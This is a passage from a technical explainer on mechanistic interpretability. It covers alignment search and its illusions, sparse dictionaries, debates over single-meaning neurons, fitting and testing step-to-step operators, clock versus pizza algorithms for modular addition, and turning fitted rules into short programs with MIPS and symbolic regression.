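The direction still doesn't match `now` perfectly. If the researcher reads the output immediately after the swap, the network gives 2 × 5 − 8 = 2, but the program gives 3 + 4 = 7. The swap has changed `before` from 4 to −1. The network doesn't store the two variables at right angles, so replacing a perpendicular component can't change one without changing the other. Whitening the states first would put the variables at right angles if the inputs were uncorrelated and averaged zero. A more flexible alignment map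 would also help, but with no restrictions on the map, almost any program can pass the test.

Later variants listed by Muratore and Mathis learn the number of directions during the search, or extend it over all positions in a text.

### The dormant pathway

Because the search looks for any direction that gives the right output, it can find one the network never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A network with three units is enough to show it:

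```
a = x
b = 0
c = x
output = 2*b + c
```

The output is always x, which reaches it through c. Nothing downstream uses a. The unit b could affect the output, but it is always 0, so the path through it is dormant.

With a base input of 3 and a source input of 7, the states are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0) adds 2 to both a and b, giving (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The swap appears to have transferred x completely, even though c still holds 3. Swapping a alone or b alone does not change the output. The swap along (1, 1, 0) changes it only because it carries the difference in a into b, which is 0 for both inputs.

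Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 Small on the names task and in GPT-2 XL on factual recall. They split a direction into the part that can affect later layers and the part that can't, then patch only the first part. If the effect largely disappears, they call the original result an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

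An unreadable part does not by itself show that a fitted direction is wrong. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later layers, and almost any fitted direction will have a component in them. Still, a program that sent x through a and b in the three-unit network would be false, whatever the error is called. Recorded activations provide a further check: b is 0 in every ordinary run, so a patched value of 2 shows that the swap has put the network in a state it does not normally reach.

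### Learning a subspace without a finished algorithm

Distributed alignment search requires a complete algorithm before the search begins, because the algorithm supplies the targets. Muratore and Mathis point out that interchange accuracy uses only the algorithm's final answer. Their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), requires only a list of the answers that correspond to the variable's possible values and a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

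One example is a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with four options labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is option C. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list is the four labels in order. The rule is that the base should take the source's position. If the correct option in the source is the fourth, a successful swap makes the network answer A.

The numbers come from the probabilities the network gives the labels. If it gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three labels 0.05, the listed labels have a total probability of 0.85. Dividing by 0.85 gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which the method treats as the network's reading of the variable. PSI pairs prompts at random and trains a subspace so that each swap produces the reading the rule specifies. The remaining arithmetic is the same as in distributed alignment search.

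PSI uses neither correct answers nor curated pairs of prompts, but on the MIB benchmark it performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it tracked the network's own answers, including wrong ones, better than a subspace trained on the correct answers did. That makes it suitable for a contract that requires the program to reproduce the network's mistakes.

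PSI still requires some preparation. To study the carry in 47 plus 38, the researcher must solve the problem and list both 85, the sum with the carry, and 75, the sum without it. And because the method uses only answers, it can't distinguish between two algorithms that respond to the swap in the same way.

Muratore and Mathis also train the subspace to produce chosen answers without a source prompt, which succeeded for 94.8% of held-out requests. They keep this separate from finding a variable because earlier work showed that the direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction for changing it. Controlling the output well is therefore weak evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

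### Sparse dictionaries

Probes, distributed alignment search and PSI all start from a variable that the researcher has named. A sparse autoencoder can suggest variables that nobody has thought of. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Training penalises approximation error and pushes most of the weights f towards zero. A transcoder uses the same idea to predict an MLP's output from its input.

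The main argument for such dictionaries is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. Three directions at 120 degrees to each other illustrate this with two units:

d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the state is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and a ReLU turns these into the correct values, 2, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active at strength 2, the same procedure gives 1, 1 and 0 instead of 2, 2 and 0. Features can therefore share dimensions if few of them are active at once. Such sharing would also make neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In this example, all three features affect the first unit.

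Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in language models is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and dictionaries can find readable features where there is no superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

Dictionaries have found features that don't show up in single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used them on an early image model and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many dictionary features are single neurons. In one exception it describes, three polysemantic neurons in one layer respond when the language model Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", and the transcoder gets a cleaner "red" feature by mixing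 two to four neurons.

The approximation error is a drawback for a surrogate program because the network still uses whatever the dictionary leaves out. An intervention should therefore change the chosen features and leave the remainder unchanged.

### Do most neurons have one main job?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers could mostly study neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the earlier view that neurons mix unrelated concepts.

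The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that both contain a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. Cammarata uses the term "recursive generalization" for the general pattern, in which a neuron comes to detect related things as it develops. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

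His estimates for language models come from samples. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that he found one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% in 2023.

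GPT-2 XL did not change between the two counts, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects a change in the tools, the standard or both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns against treating it as a like-for-like improvement. With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the more serious uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises a similar objection. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that an account of individual neurons would be incomplete, because neurons may have combined effects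 that aren't apparent from their separate descriptions.

Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the Qwen audit as preliminary. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, but reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret in a version with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data. This is encouraging for future networks, but it doesn't help decode the original.

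In a technical companion published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) claim that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They group the subcircuits around a neuron into modes of operation and compare neurons with random directions. They test a description by using it to detect when a neuron fires, identify its mode, simulate its activations and write new inputs that activate it. These tests are more relevant to a surrogate program than a count of meanings is, because the program has to predict the neuron's value, including the offshoots.

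*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But the same neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A program could treat this neuron as a single variable, "write John", with two separate conditions for setting it.

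However, a single neuron will often be too small a unit. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of at most 128 neurons that were both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer, and found them for 10.3% of held-out prompts. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. A program that stored such a fact in one variable would need an alignment map covering all of those neurons.

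## Estimating how the variables change from step to step

Coordinates describe what the network stores at one moment. The operator gives their next values. With z for the coordinates and u for the input, it is a function F such that

z_{i+1} = F(z_i, u_i)

Every recorded step is an example of F. The researcher has to choose a form for F and fit it to these examples.

### Discrete variables

If the coordinates take only a few values, counting is enough:

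P(z′ | z, u) = N(z, u, z′) / N(z, u)

N(z, u) is the number of recorded steps with state z and input u, and N(z, u, z′) is the number of those that led to z′. A trained network usually runs deterministically, so each ratio N(z, u, z′)/N(z, u) should be 0 or 1. If the steps for one pair (z, u) split 70 to 30 between two next states, closure has probably failed, as it did when the binary adder's four clusters were reduced to two.

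The rarest entry in the binary adder's table had about 220 visits. With n visits and no exception, we can be 95% confident that exceptions make up less than about 3/n of cases, which is 1.4% here. If an entry has no visits, the researcher can set the hidden state to the centre of the entry's cluster and supply the missing input.

### Continuous variables

For continuous coordinates, the usual first attempt is a linear rule:

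z_{i+1} = A z_i + B u_i + c

A describes how the coordinates carry over, B how the input enters, and c is a constant. Least squares chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. If each row of a matrix X holds one step's z, u and the number 1, and the same row of Y holds the next z, the solution is

Θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

where Θ contains A, B and c stacked on top of each other (transposed). Three steps are enough for an invented network with one coordinate and one input:

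| z | u | Next z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1.81 |

The first and third steps have the same input, so their results differ only because of z. Subtracting one result from the other gives 0.9A = 0.81, so A = 0.9. The second step then gives c = 0, and the first gives B = 0.5. The network keeps a running total that loses a tenth of its value at every step.

### Fixed points

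Most recurrent networks are not linear overall, but they are nearly linear close to a fixed point, a state h* that the update leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, find such points by starting from many states that the network visits and minimising

q(h) = ½‖f(h, u) − h‖²

which is zero exactly when h is a fixed point. They also use slow points, where q is small but not zero. Near either kind of point, a matrix J of slopes describes the motion. At a fixed point,

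h_{i+1} − h* ≈ J(h_i − h*)

The eigenvectors of J are the directions along which it only multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue. With an eigenvalue of 0.98, a displacement shrinks to 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of its size after 50 steps. People describe this as a memory of about 50 steps, from the formula 1/(1 − 0.98). The result changes quickly near 1, and an eigenvalue of 0.99 gives 100 steps. An eigenvalue of exactly 1 preserves the displacement, a larger one amplifies it, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate.

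A single unit with the update h′ = tanh(2h) has fixed points at about −0.96, 0 and 0.96. The slope is 2 at 0, so states near 0 move away from it, and 0.17 at the other two, so states near those points quickly settle there. Starting from 0.1, the unit goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85 on its way to 0.96. It therefore stores one bit, and a surrogate program can replace the unit's value with its sign. A single straight line fitted to all the states would hide this two-state behavior.

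Each approximation holds only near its own fixed point and for the input used to find that point. A network that receives a different input at every step may never come close to any of its fixed points.

### Linear rules for functions of the coordinates

Koopman methods keep a linear rule but apply it to a longer list φ(z) of functions of the coordinates:

φ(z_{i+1}) = K φ(z_i)

Suppose p′ = 0.9p and q′ = 0.5q + p². The square makes the second rule nonlinear. If we add r = p² as a third variable, then r′ = 0.81r and q′ = 0.5q + r, so the system is exactly linear and least squares can estimate K as before.

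The hard part is choosing the functions. For p′ = p − p², adding p² to the list requires adding p³ and p⁴, which require still higher powers, without end. In practice, researchers cut the list off and accept some error. Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, fitted operators of this kind to networks trained on tasks such as copying sequences and classifying the sentiment of text, and used the eigenvectors to study each network's dominant features. A matrix over a hundred functions may be convenient to analyse, but it isn't a short program, so the method is useful for decoding when a few functions are enough.

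### Testing closure

Any of these operators can fit well even if the coordinates leave out something the network uses. One predictive test of closure is to fit the operator twice, once from z and u alone and once with the rest of the hidden state, r, added. If adding r reduces the error on held-out runs, the coordinates may be incomplete.

The other test is an intervention. The researcher keeps z and u the same, changes r, runs the network for one step and checks whether the next z has changed. The new r should come from another recorded state with the same z.

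The tests can give different results. Suppose a network keeps two copies of a number, z and r, and updates both to (z + r)/2 + u. The copies are always equal in the recordings, so r doesn't improve the prediction of the next z. But raising r alone by 1 raises the next z by 0.5. So z correctly fails the intervention test, because the variable is the average of the two copies.

A fit can also wrongly suggest that a variable is missing when the operator has the wrong form. Suppose the network computes z′ = z² and also stores z² in a unit that nothing reads. A linear fit from z alone is poor, and adding that unit makes it perfect, but changing the unit doesn't affect the next z. The coordinates are already closed because z alone determines the next z, so the researcher needs a nonlinear rule instead of another variable.

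Closure doesn't guarantee that the coordinates determine the output. A coordinate that is always 0 is perfectly closed and useless.

### How a good fit can be wrong

Correlated inputs can make A and B impossible to separate. Suppose someone records the leaky running total by holding each input constant until the state settles, and keeps only the settled steps. The state is then always 5u, because 0.9 × 5u + 0.5u = 5u. With c = 0, every pair with 5A + B = 5 fits these recordings without error:

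| A | B | What the rule implies | Next z from z = 0, u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | The total loses a tenth per step | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | The total never changes | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | The network has no memory | 10 |

Software may return any of these estimates without a warning. XᵀX is singular or nearly singular, so A and B vary widely between subsets of the data while the predictions hardly change. Randomly varying the inputs or setting z by hand solves the problem.

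A fit can also average over two regimes. If a network keeps z on half the steps and resets it to 0 on the others, least squares gives A = 0.5, which describes a gradual decay that never happens. Plotting the errors against z shows two lines, at 0.5z and −0.5z. The researcher should then find what switches the network between regimes and fit each regime separately.

A variable missing from z often persists for several steps. When it does, the operator's errors are in the same direction several times in a row, and adding earlier values of z improves the prediction. Because the whole hidden state has been recorded, the researcher can search it for a direction that predicts the errors.

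Errors also accumulate, because a surrogate program continues from its own last result, whereas a one-step test restarts from the recorded state each time. If the program gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, 0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5% of 50-step runs are free of error. For 90% of runs to be free of error, it needs about 99.8% accuracy per step. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult runs, so more runs are free of error than they would be if errors were independent.

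For continuous coordinates, the eigenvalues determine how much errors accumulate. If the operator is off by 0.01 in the same direction at every step, the total error levels off at 0.01/(1 − λ), where λ is the eigenvalue. This total is 0.02 when λ is 0.5 and 0.5 when λ is 0.98. If λ is 1 or more, the error grows without limit. The operator should therefore run unaided for as many steps as the behavioural contract requires.

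### Modular addition as a rotation

Sometimes the operator has a structure that a general matrix would obscure. In modular addition, the best-studied case, sums wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. No linear rule on the numbers themselves can reproduce the jump from 12 back to 1.

A Koopman-style change of coordinates removes the jump. Place each number a on a circle at the angle wa, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding b turns the point through the angle wb:

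cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For any given b, this rule is linear. A rotation matrix has one free parameter, its angle, compared with four for a general 2 × 2 matrix.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found these coordinates in a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. Here the steps go through the network's layers instead of through time. The angles are w_k = 2πk/113, and the network mainly uses the five frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It scores each possible answer c by a weighted sum of the five values cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which all reach their maximum of 1 when c is correct.

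The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency separates the correct answer from the wrong ones poorly. With any single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.998. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from the correct one, would score about 2.6.

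Nanda and colleagues looked for this algorithm in the network's weights, activations and scores. The weights between the MLP neurons and the scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they projected the MLP's activations onto those directions, multiples of cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. They then fitted the five weights by least squares, and the resulting formula explained 95% of the variance in all 113³ scores.

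The ablations give stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the prediction loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

Keeping only those directions halved the original loss. They are therefore sufficient for the task, but the formula is cleaner than the network.

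### The clock and the pizza

Knowing that the network computes cos(w(a + b)) doesn't tell us how it does so. One way is to use the angle-addition identity, which multiplies a quantity from a by a quantity from b. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the clock algorithm and describes another that avoids the multiplication.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15° and a distance of 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network can double an angle t using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. Combined with a matching formula for sin 2t, this gives about 27° here, which is still closest to 1 o'clock.

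The two algorithms score an answer c differently:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre itself. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 also have their midpoints at the centre, so their different sums cannot be distinguished using one circle. Networks therefore use several circles, since numbers opposite on one need not be opposite on another.

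Both algorithms can answer every question correctly, so match accuracy does not separate them. Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant, and compared them in several ways:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
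| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the vector for a has the same effect on the scores as that change to the vector for b. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, but in a product the effect of changing a depends on b. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 when a − b determines the score of the correct answer, as the pizza formula predicts.

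In the network with constant attention, Zhong and colleagues also kept only one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network's errors occurred at the values of a − b where the extra factor is smallest. These results are strong evidence that the network does not use the clock.

Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the ordinary attention they kept between the two extremes and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock. But neither formula is a safe default for a new network, because only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the study left largely unexplained.

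### What later studies changed

Several newer papers argue that the two algorithms are closer than they first appeared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates that are close together on its circle, and the correct answer is the one that appears in every set.

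This account predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this in clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs. It also revises a detail in Nanda and colleagues' description. Neurons in the first MLP layer mostly add a wave that depends on a to one that depends on b, and products of waves become important only in later layers.

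Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and claim that the clock does not arise naturally. They plotted the inputs to neurons that share a frequency in one of the published clock networks. The points formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, instead of the circle a clock would produce. Networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention also responded to a and b in very similar ways, across 703 trained networks of each type.

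However, their appendix weakens the claim that nothing separates the two types. The types differed clearly in gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.775 between their distributions, compared with 0.208 for distance irrelevance. They also report that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention contain a product term, and that attention acts there as a weak nonlinearity. Gradient symmetricity measures the response to a small intervention, so a surrogate program that treated both types identically would mispredict the effects of some interventions. The evidence for a shared geometry in the first layer is stronger than the evidence for a fully shared operator.

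In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare networks without naming their algorithms. They alter parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour, then check whether each altered version still resembles its original more than it resembles the other network. The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the comparison cannot distinguish the two networks. For hand-written transformers that check whether a list is a permutation, different programs based on sorting scored 0.43 against one another on average, but 0.01 against programs based on counting. A graded score would suit the clock and pizza algorithms better than a verdict of "same" or "different", although Sun and Toneva did not test theirs on modular addition.

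*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of how the waves combine, though for an even simpler network. It studies two-layer networks trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron specialises in one frequency and adds a noisy amount to the score of every possible answer. The paper proves that if the neurons are evenly spread and square their inputs, most of the noise cancels, leaving a peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9, the score is highest for 14, with smaller peaks at 10 and 18.

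He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across neurons, leaving only the |x| parts. The pizza algorithm also relies on the absolute value.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found the circular coordinates, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small set of frequencies in recurrent networks. But finding a circle does not establish that the network adds on it. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), language models represent the months on a circle with 12 positions, yet Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary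 addition. That mechanism uses circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A rotation fitted to the 12-month circle could therefore predict the right month without describing how the model finds it.

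## Turning the fitted rules into short code

A fitted operator is usually a table of values or a list of coefficients. Symbolic regression then searches for a short formula that gives the same values. The right search method depends on whether the variables are bits, integers or continuous quantities.

### From a table to a formula

For bits, a correct formula always exists. The researcher takes every row of the table where the result is 1, describes it, and joins the descriptions with "or". For the carry in the binary adder, this gives:

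```
new_b = (not b and c and d) or (b and not c and d)
        or (b and c and not d) or (b and c and d)
```

Boolean minimisation shortens such a formula by merging terms that differ in one variable. The first and last terms differ only in b, so they merge into `c and d`. Merging the other pairs in the same way gives:

```
new_b = (c and d) or (b and d) or (b and c)
```

Merging doesn't shorten every formula. The parity of ten bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and its formula has 512 terms. No two of these merge, because changing any single bit changes the answer. Michaud and colleagues therefore also try writing the result as a function of how many inputs are 1, whenever the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Parity becomes "the sum is odd", and the carry becomes `b + c + d > 1`. Their program keeps whichever formula is shorter.

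A minimiser can fill rows that never appeared in the recordings with whatever values make the formula shortest, but each of those values is an untested prediction about the network.

For integers, the first thing to try is a linear fit with rounding. One of the tasks Michaud and colleagues used is a simulated spring, where a velocity v changes according to a position x and an input force u. Least squares might give these coefficients (the numbers are invented):

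new v = 0.998v − 1.003x + 0.999u + 0.002

Rounding the fitted coefficients gives v − x + u. The researcher should then check the rounded rule against every row, because a small change in a coefficient matters when the variable is large. For example, rounding 0.96 to 1 changes the result by 1 when the variable is 25.

If no linear rule fits, a program can try every short formula. Michaud and colleagues used the brute-force solver from an earlier system called AI Feynman. It writes formulas in reverse Polish notation, where each operation follows the values it applies to, so |a| − c becomes `aAc-`. This notation needs no brackets, which makes it easy to list every valid string of symbols. The solver tests formulas of up to six symbols on 100 data points and stops at the first one that matches them all.

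This approach is limited because the number of possible formulas grows quickly with their length. With two variables, no constants and the solver's ten operations, there are about 65,000 formulas of up to six symbols and about 590 million of up to ten. The larger of two numbers can be written as a + (b − a)·H(b − a), where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, but that takes ten symbols. The formula's length may be why the method failed on the running maximum and minimum, although Michaud and colleagues don't give a reason for those two failures.

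Genetic symbolic regression can find longer formulas because it doesn't try every possible one. PySR, an open-source tool by Miles Cranmer, keeps a population of formulas and repeatedly copies the better ones with random changes, such as replacing a plus with a times or swapping parts between two formulas. A numerical optimiser tunes the constants, which makes the method suitable for continuous variables. The search can miss the best formula, and two runs may give different results, so repeating the search is worthwhile. PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each length, and the researcher chooses among them.

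### Weighing errors against length

A hypothetical network stores two integers, p and q, each from 0 to 31. The table for its next value has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries, and each entry is also a number from 0 to 31. A search has returned several candidates.

The minimum-description-length principle compares formulas by how many bits it would take to write down the whole table using each one. This is the length of the formula plus the length of a list of its mistakes. Suppose each symbol takes 4 bits and each constant another 5. Correcting a wrong entry takes 15 bits, 10 to identify the entry and 5 for its value.

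| Candidate | Bits for the formula | Wrong entries | Bits for corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `p - q` | 12 | 500 | 7,500 | 7,512 |
| `abs(p - q)` | 16 | 7 | 105 | 121 |
| `min(abs(p - q), 29)` | 29 | 1 | 15 | 44 |
| The same, with a patch for p = q = 7 | 79 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| The full table | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 5,120 |

The third candidate is the best. It is 13 bits longer than `abs(p - q)` but removes six mistakes, all in cases where the difference is 30 or 31 and the network returns 29. The patch uses 50 bits to remove one mistake that takes only 15 bits to list.

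A short formula is less likely than a long one to fit the data by accident. There are at most 2²⁹ formulas of 29 bits, far too few for one of them to match 1,023 entries by chance. But 50 extra bits allow up to 2⁵⁰ patches, and a single exception can take only 2¹⁵ forms. Some patch would probably have fitted any exception, so the fit of this one is not evidence that it is correct. The researcher should rerun the network at p = q = 7 to find out whether the exception is a recording error or something the network really does.

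With continuous variables, the corrections are the differences between predicted and actual values, and halving the typical error saves about one bit per recorded value. The principle therefore allows long formulas when there is a lot of data. Reducing the error by 1% saves about 15 bits over 1,000 recorded values, enough to encode three or four more symbols, and about 14,500 bits over a million values. With that much data, the size limit in the behavioural contract is what keeps the program readable.

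### MIPS and its 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), the first full test of this approach on recurrent networks. For each task, MIPS finds a small network that makes no errors in testing, and simplifies its weights and tabulates its hidden states as described earlier. It then looks for a formula for each variable and inserts the formulas into a Python template that already contains the loop over the inputs.

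The benchmark had 62 tasks on lists of 10 or 20 numbers, including sums, delays, parities and simple physics. MIPS solved 32 and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, so together they solved 43.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, is now dated. GPT-4 Turbo saw only one input list and one output list of ten numbers each and had three attempts, while the networks trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples. It found the rule for sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not for the last two or three, which suggests that luck played a large part. Michaud and colleagues say that their benchmark can't show that MIPS is better than any language model. The more lasting result is that MIPS wrote 32 correct programs without having learned from any human code.

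Simplifying the weights first made a large difference to some of these programs. This is the program for the sum of the last five numbers without that step, with x as the current input:

```
a = 198;  b = -11;  c = -3;  d = 483;  e = 0
for each input x:
    new_a = 190 - b + c
    new_b = 480 + x + b - c - d - e
    new_c = 8 + b - e
    new_d = 472 - x - b + e
    new_e = a + b - e - 187
    replace a, b, c, d, e by their new values
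    output 483 - d
```

And this is the program after the network had been put into the normal form described earlier:

```
a = b = c = d = e = 0
for each input x:
    e = d;  d = c;  c = b;  b = a;  a = x
    output a + b + c + d + e
```

Both programs are correct, but the second has 10 terms where the first has 22, and it is easy to see what it does. It keeps the last five inputs and adds them up. The first program holds the same information, but mixed across its variables. For example, its b + d − 472 is always the previous input, which the second program stores as b. No formula search on the first program's variables would have produced the second program, because the extra terms come from the choice of variables.

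### Why MIPS failed on the other tasks

Michaud and colleagues describe two main kinds of failure. In one, the lookup table is almost right but contains a few wrong integers, because noise or a nonlinearity in the network blurred the hidden states. This happened on a task whose output is the difference between the absolute values of two successive numbers. The formula |a| − |b| has only five symbols, well within the solver's limit. Michaud and colleagues say a person can work out the rule from the flawed table.

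The solver requires a perfect match, so a few wrong entries can make it reject the correct formula. If 1% of entries are wrong, the correct formula passes 100 random checks only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time. If 5% are wrong, it almost never passes. Counting corrections in bits, as above, would allow the solver to select the correct formula despite a few wrong entries. It would also produce a list of exceptions, which the researcher could check against the network.

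The other failure occurs when the network computes with continuous quantities. MIPS assumes that a network has a finite set of distinct states, and Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is false for networks that output the most frequent number in the input so far.

Here is an invented example of how that can happen. To find the majority among bits, a network could track k, the lead of 1s over 0s, but store it as h = k/(1 + |k|). Leads of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then become 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80. The gaps keep shrinking, so the states don't form an evenly spaced grid, and by a lead of 20 the gap is only 0.0024. A search that allows decimals could still find the exact rule for a new 1 when h isn't negative:

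h′ = 1/(2 − h)

This is short and accurate, but few readers would recognise it as adding one to a counter, because they would first have to convert h back to k. Michaud and colleagues suggest adding floating-point variables to MIPS. This would probably let MIPS solve some of these tasks, but the resulting programs might need a further change of variables before anyone could understand them.

### Language models as proposers

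A language model can replace the formula search. The researcher gives it the table, or the circuit and some recordings, and asks for a program. Ordinary software compares the program's outputs with the network's and returns any inputs on which they differ, and the model tries again. The model can propose a sort or a nested loop, which a six-symbol search would never reach. It is also likely to propose something it has seen before, so a plausible program needs the same tests as any other.

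A more direct approach is to have a language model read a network's weights as text. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this, and called the ability weight-space programming. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes one example, in which Astra correctly identified a small network as a player of the video game Pong.

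Their best-known result came from editing a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* that Astra traced the repetition to a direction written by the MLPs in two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. On another small model, which rarely repeated itself, the best edit raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. This suggests that the first edit raised the score by reducing repetition, not by adding mathematical ability.

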